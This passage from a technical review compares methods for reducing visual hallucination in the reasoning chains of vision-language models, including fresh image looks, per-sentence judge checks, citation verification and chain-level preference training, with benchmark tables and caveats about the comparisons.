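and that of "3" was 0.480. The gap was only 0.02, so GRIT-3B examined the image, wrote that the number was 300, and chose "3". The model then completed the number without another look. The existing evidence had slightly favoured the wrong digit, so the correction came entirely from the fresh look.

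GRIT-3B has to choose one of the tokens it receives, so if the model is uncertain between "ball" and "glove" and the image contains neither, either choice may lead to a false claim. A false evidence sentence would also influence every later step. ECRD does not recheck the image when the model is confident but wrong.

On Liu and colleagues' RH-Bench, ECRD raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's perception accuracy from 50.2% to 57.1% and its reasoning accuracy from 39.6% to 46.4%. RH-AUC, the combined score across chain lengths, rose from 0.51 to 0.58. The paper reports this relative gain as a 13.7% improvement. Without the fresh looks, perception accuracy reached 53.3%, so they account for a little over half of the perception gain.

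Zhang and colleagues also compared several methods on TreeBench, a benchmark of detailed perception and spatial reasoning. All the methods in the table use Qwen2.5-VL-7B or a model trained from it.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 37.0 |
| Woodpecker, which corrects a finished answer | 36.3 |
| DeepEyes, trained to zoom in | 37.5 |
| ViperGPT, which writes and runs code | 38.3 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, trained to zoom in | 39.0 |
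| Several chains with a majority vote | 39.0 |
| Ghosh and colleagues' description method | 39.5 |
| ECRD without fresh looks | 40.7 |
| ECRD with a general 3B model for the fresh looks | 43.7 |
| ECRD with GRIT-3B | 47.9 |
| TreeVGR, trained to write boxes in its chain | 50.4 |

The comparison of ViperGPT with ECRD is the closest one here to a test of a format against fresh evidence. ECRD scored almost 10 points higher, but ViperGPT's code calls vision tools, so its result does not show the effect of a format alone. TreeVGR, which writes bounding boxes, has the best score, but it needed reinforcement learning to reach it, and its developers also created TreeBench.

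GRIT-3B scored only 30.1% when it answered the TreeBench questions itself. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain does not come from a stronger perception model. GRIT-3B might still see some details better than the larger model, since its training focused on locating objects, and the general 3B model helped less. On HallusionBench, each fresh look added only about 1.4 seconds to the 11.7 seconds a question took without any.

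### Judging each step against the image

Most of these results are accuracy scores. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, come much closer to measuring the share of false visual claims in a chain. A judge model describes the image, then splits the chain into sentences and labels each one as perception or reasoning. It marks a perception sentence as unfaithful if the image does not support it. The score is

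$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception sentences}}{\text{all perception sentences}}$$

where UPR stands for "unfaithful perception rate". Reasoning sentences do not count, so a subtraction error does not raise the score. A sentence with three false claims counts the same as a sentence with one.

Two of the researchers labelled 300 chains by hand to test the judges. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with their labels, where 1 is perfect agreement.

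| Judge | Number of perception sentences | Number of unfaithful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The better judges were much more reliable at recognising a visual claim than at telling whether it was true. Even the best judge's agreement score of 0.69 may be too high, because the researchers compared the number of unfaithful sentences in each chain, and a judge could match that number while flagging different sentences. Agreement also varied by subject, from 0.56 on science questions to 0.82 on university-level ones.

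The same paper presents a way to correct the chains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finds the first unfaithful sentence, and the original model rewrites it under an instruction to describe what the image shows. The model has up to three attempts at the rewrite, then continues from the new sentence, and the checking starts again. Claude 4 Sonnet then scores the result. The table shows the effect on ThinkLite-VL-7B.

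| Benchmark | UPR (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro, perception questions | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |

These large reductions are in a share, so a change in chain length cannot directly explain them. The rewritten sentences could be vaguer, though, and the paper does not report how many visual claims remained. Of the 5,532 sentences the checker flagged, 2,217 were still unfaithful after three attempts. Uppaal and colleagues suggest the model could not see the relevant detail in those cases.

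One Claude model corrected the chains and another scored them, which could exaggerate the improvement if both make the same mistakes. A test with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the checker suggests that this is not the main explanation, because UPR on MMVP still fell to 2.1%, almost as low as with Claude. When ThinkLite-VL checked its own sentences, UPR fell only to 6.5%, so most of the benefit depends on a stronger model.

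Reducing false sentences did not always improve accuracy. With the Qwen checker, accuracy on MMVP fell from 35.0% to 32.0%. With the Claude checker, OpenVLThinker's UPR on the same benchmark fell from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy also fell, from 50.7% to 47.7%. Where accuracy rose, the checker may have revealed the answer. If the question is whether there is a ball and the checker rejects the sentence "there is a ball", the model can infer the answer from the rejection, with little need to check the image again.

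### Citing evidence for each step

A system can also require each step to cite its evidence. *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026) describes such a system, built around LLaVA-CoT, which reasons in labelled blocks. The system searches for relevant text before LLaVA-CoT answers. A matching program then adds missing citations, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B checks the cited claims against their sources and the image. If it finds a serious error, the system searches again and retries, making at most three attempts in total.

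The researchers tested three versions on 1,000 questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. All three kept the labelled blocks.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Steps supported by retrieved text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled blocks only | 73.0 | 12.5 |
| With retrieved text | 70.4 | 31.8 |
| With retrieved text, added citations, a checker and retries | 87.1 | 40.8 |

The layout stayed the same, so it cannot account for the 14-point rise. The cause is less clear, because the citations, the checker and the retries were all added together. The checker reached the right verdict only 52.5% of the time. In an earlier version, an 8-billion-parameter checker was right 9.9% of the time and gave no useful feedback, yet the system's accuracy was still 4.3 points higher than with retrieval alone, so correct verdicts were not the only source of improvement.

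The results are also weak evidence about visual hallucination, partly because almost half of the questions had no image. The paper reports a "hallucination rate" of 59.2%, but this appears to be the share of steps that the retrieved text did not support, so a correct description of the picture could count as a hallucination. Despite the citation rule, only 24% of factual sentences had a citation.

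### Training on the chain

Preference training gives a model pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Two 2026 studies that share several authors apply it to reasoning chains.

In February, Fang and colleagues published a method that keeps the reasoning chain free-form and combines their shortened chains with preference training. The model learns to prefer corrected chains, which Qwen3-VL produces using the image and the right answer. It also learns to reject chains that the researchers induced by covering parts of the image or by telling the model to rely on its expectations.

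Kong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Matters*, published in May, found that ordinary preference training teaches a model little about its chain. Training on whole responses reduced hallucination about as much as training on pairs that differed only in the answer. They therefore added a term that keeps the good answer *a* fixed and changes the chain:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid x, c_{\text{good}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, c_{\text{good}})} - \log\frac{\pi(a \mid x, c_{\text{bad}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x, c_{\text{bad}})}$$

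Here *x* is the image and question, π is the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is a copy from before this stage. Training increases the difference, so the good answer becomes relatively more likely after a good chain than after a bad one. The good chains come from a search in which Qwen3-VL scores the candidates. The researchers make the bad ones by deleting the 20% of words that attend most to the image.

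Both studies had the models describe 300 COCO photographs before and after training.

| Model | Fang and colleagues: CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> (%) | Kong and colleagues: CHAIR<sub>s</sub> (%) | CHAIR<sub>i</sub> (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | 36.7 → 35.0 | 8.2 → 7.4 | 36.7 → 21.7 | 7.6 → 6.2 |
| MM-Eureka | 44.0 → 40.0 | 8.6 → 7.7 | 34.0 → 21.3 | 7.5 → 5.4 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 41.7 → 38.0 | 7.8 → 7.3 | 30.7 → 18.7 | 7.5 → 4.9 |

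The second method looks far better, but MM-Eureka's score before training differs by 10 points between the studies, so their test conditions cannot have been the same.

Part of the larger improvement also comes from the models describing less. For R1-OneVision, the share of responses with an invented object fell by 41%, while the share of object mentions that were false fell by 18%. On AMBER, the share of MM-Eureka's descriptions with a hallucination fell from 21.2% to 16.2%, but the share of false object mentions barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.9%, and the descriptions covered fewer of the real objects (56.2%, down from 59.3%). R1-OneVision's share of false mentions on AMBER fell more, from 6.6% to 4.4%, but its coverage also fell, from 63.7% to 59.5%. By contrast, Fang and colleagues report that their training made descriptions more detailed.

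Kong and colleagues' extra term makes the answer depend more on the chain, which helps when the chain is right but may hurt when it is wrong. In Lyu and colleagues' planted-sentence experiment, models sometimes recovered from a wrong chain by going back to the image. A model trained to follow its chain more closely might do this less often. The bad chains used in training also have words missing, so the model could learn to distrust damaged sentences instead of false ones.

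### Layout, evidence and checks compared

HallusionBench is the benchmark that most of these methods share with the structured formats.

| Change | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tags added to the same staged text (LLaVA-CoT) | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 45.0 → 47.8 |
| Plan before seeing the image, instead of a free-form chain | Four proprietary models | 62.7 → 65.8 |
| Training on chains built from scene graphs (*SceneAlign*) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.3 → 62.9 |
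| Crops (*ClueTracer*) | MM-Eureka | 58.5 → 65.1 |
| Checks on each sentence (Uppaal and colleagues) | ThinkLite-VL-7B | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| Fresh looks and evidence sentences (ECRD) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.3 → 72.5 |

Fresh looks at the image and checks on each step produced larger gains than the structured formats, at 7 to 11 points compared with 3 to 6. This ranking is only suggestive, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B's baseline score differs by 4 points between two of the studies, only the first row tests the effect of a layout alone, and the last three methods all use a second attempt or a second model.

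None of these experiments varies both the layout and the check independently. LLaVA-CoT's developers removed the tags and kept the text, but their comparison had no checker. Rao and colleagues removed the checker and kept the labelled blocks, but did not test their checker on a free-form chain. Kong and colleagues first train their models to write in structured steps, and their main ablation removes the new training term, the search and the word deletion but keeps the structured format. A direct test would have one model write a free-form chain and a labelled chain, each with and without the same checker, and count total and false visual claims in all four versions.

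Such a test could also show whether a layout makes the checker more accurate. Uppaal and colleagues' judges already reliably found the visual claims in free-form chains, so a field labelled "description" might add little. The judges had more trouble deciding whether a claim was true, and coordinates might help with that. In an informal trial, the researchers gave their judge bounding boxes from an automatic detector, but the boxes were often wrong and rarely helped. The reasoning model's own boxes would need to be more accurate to help much.
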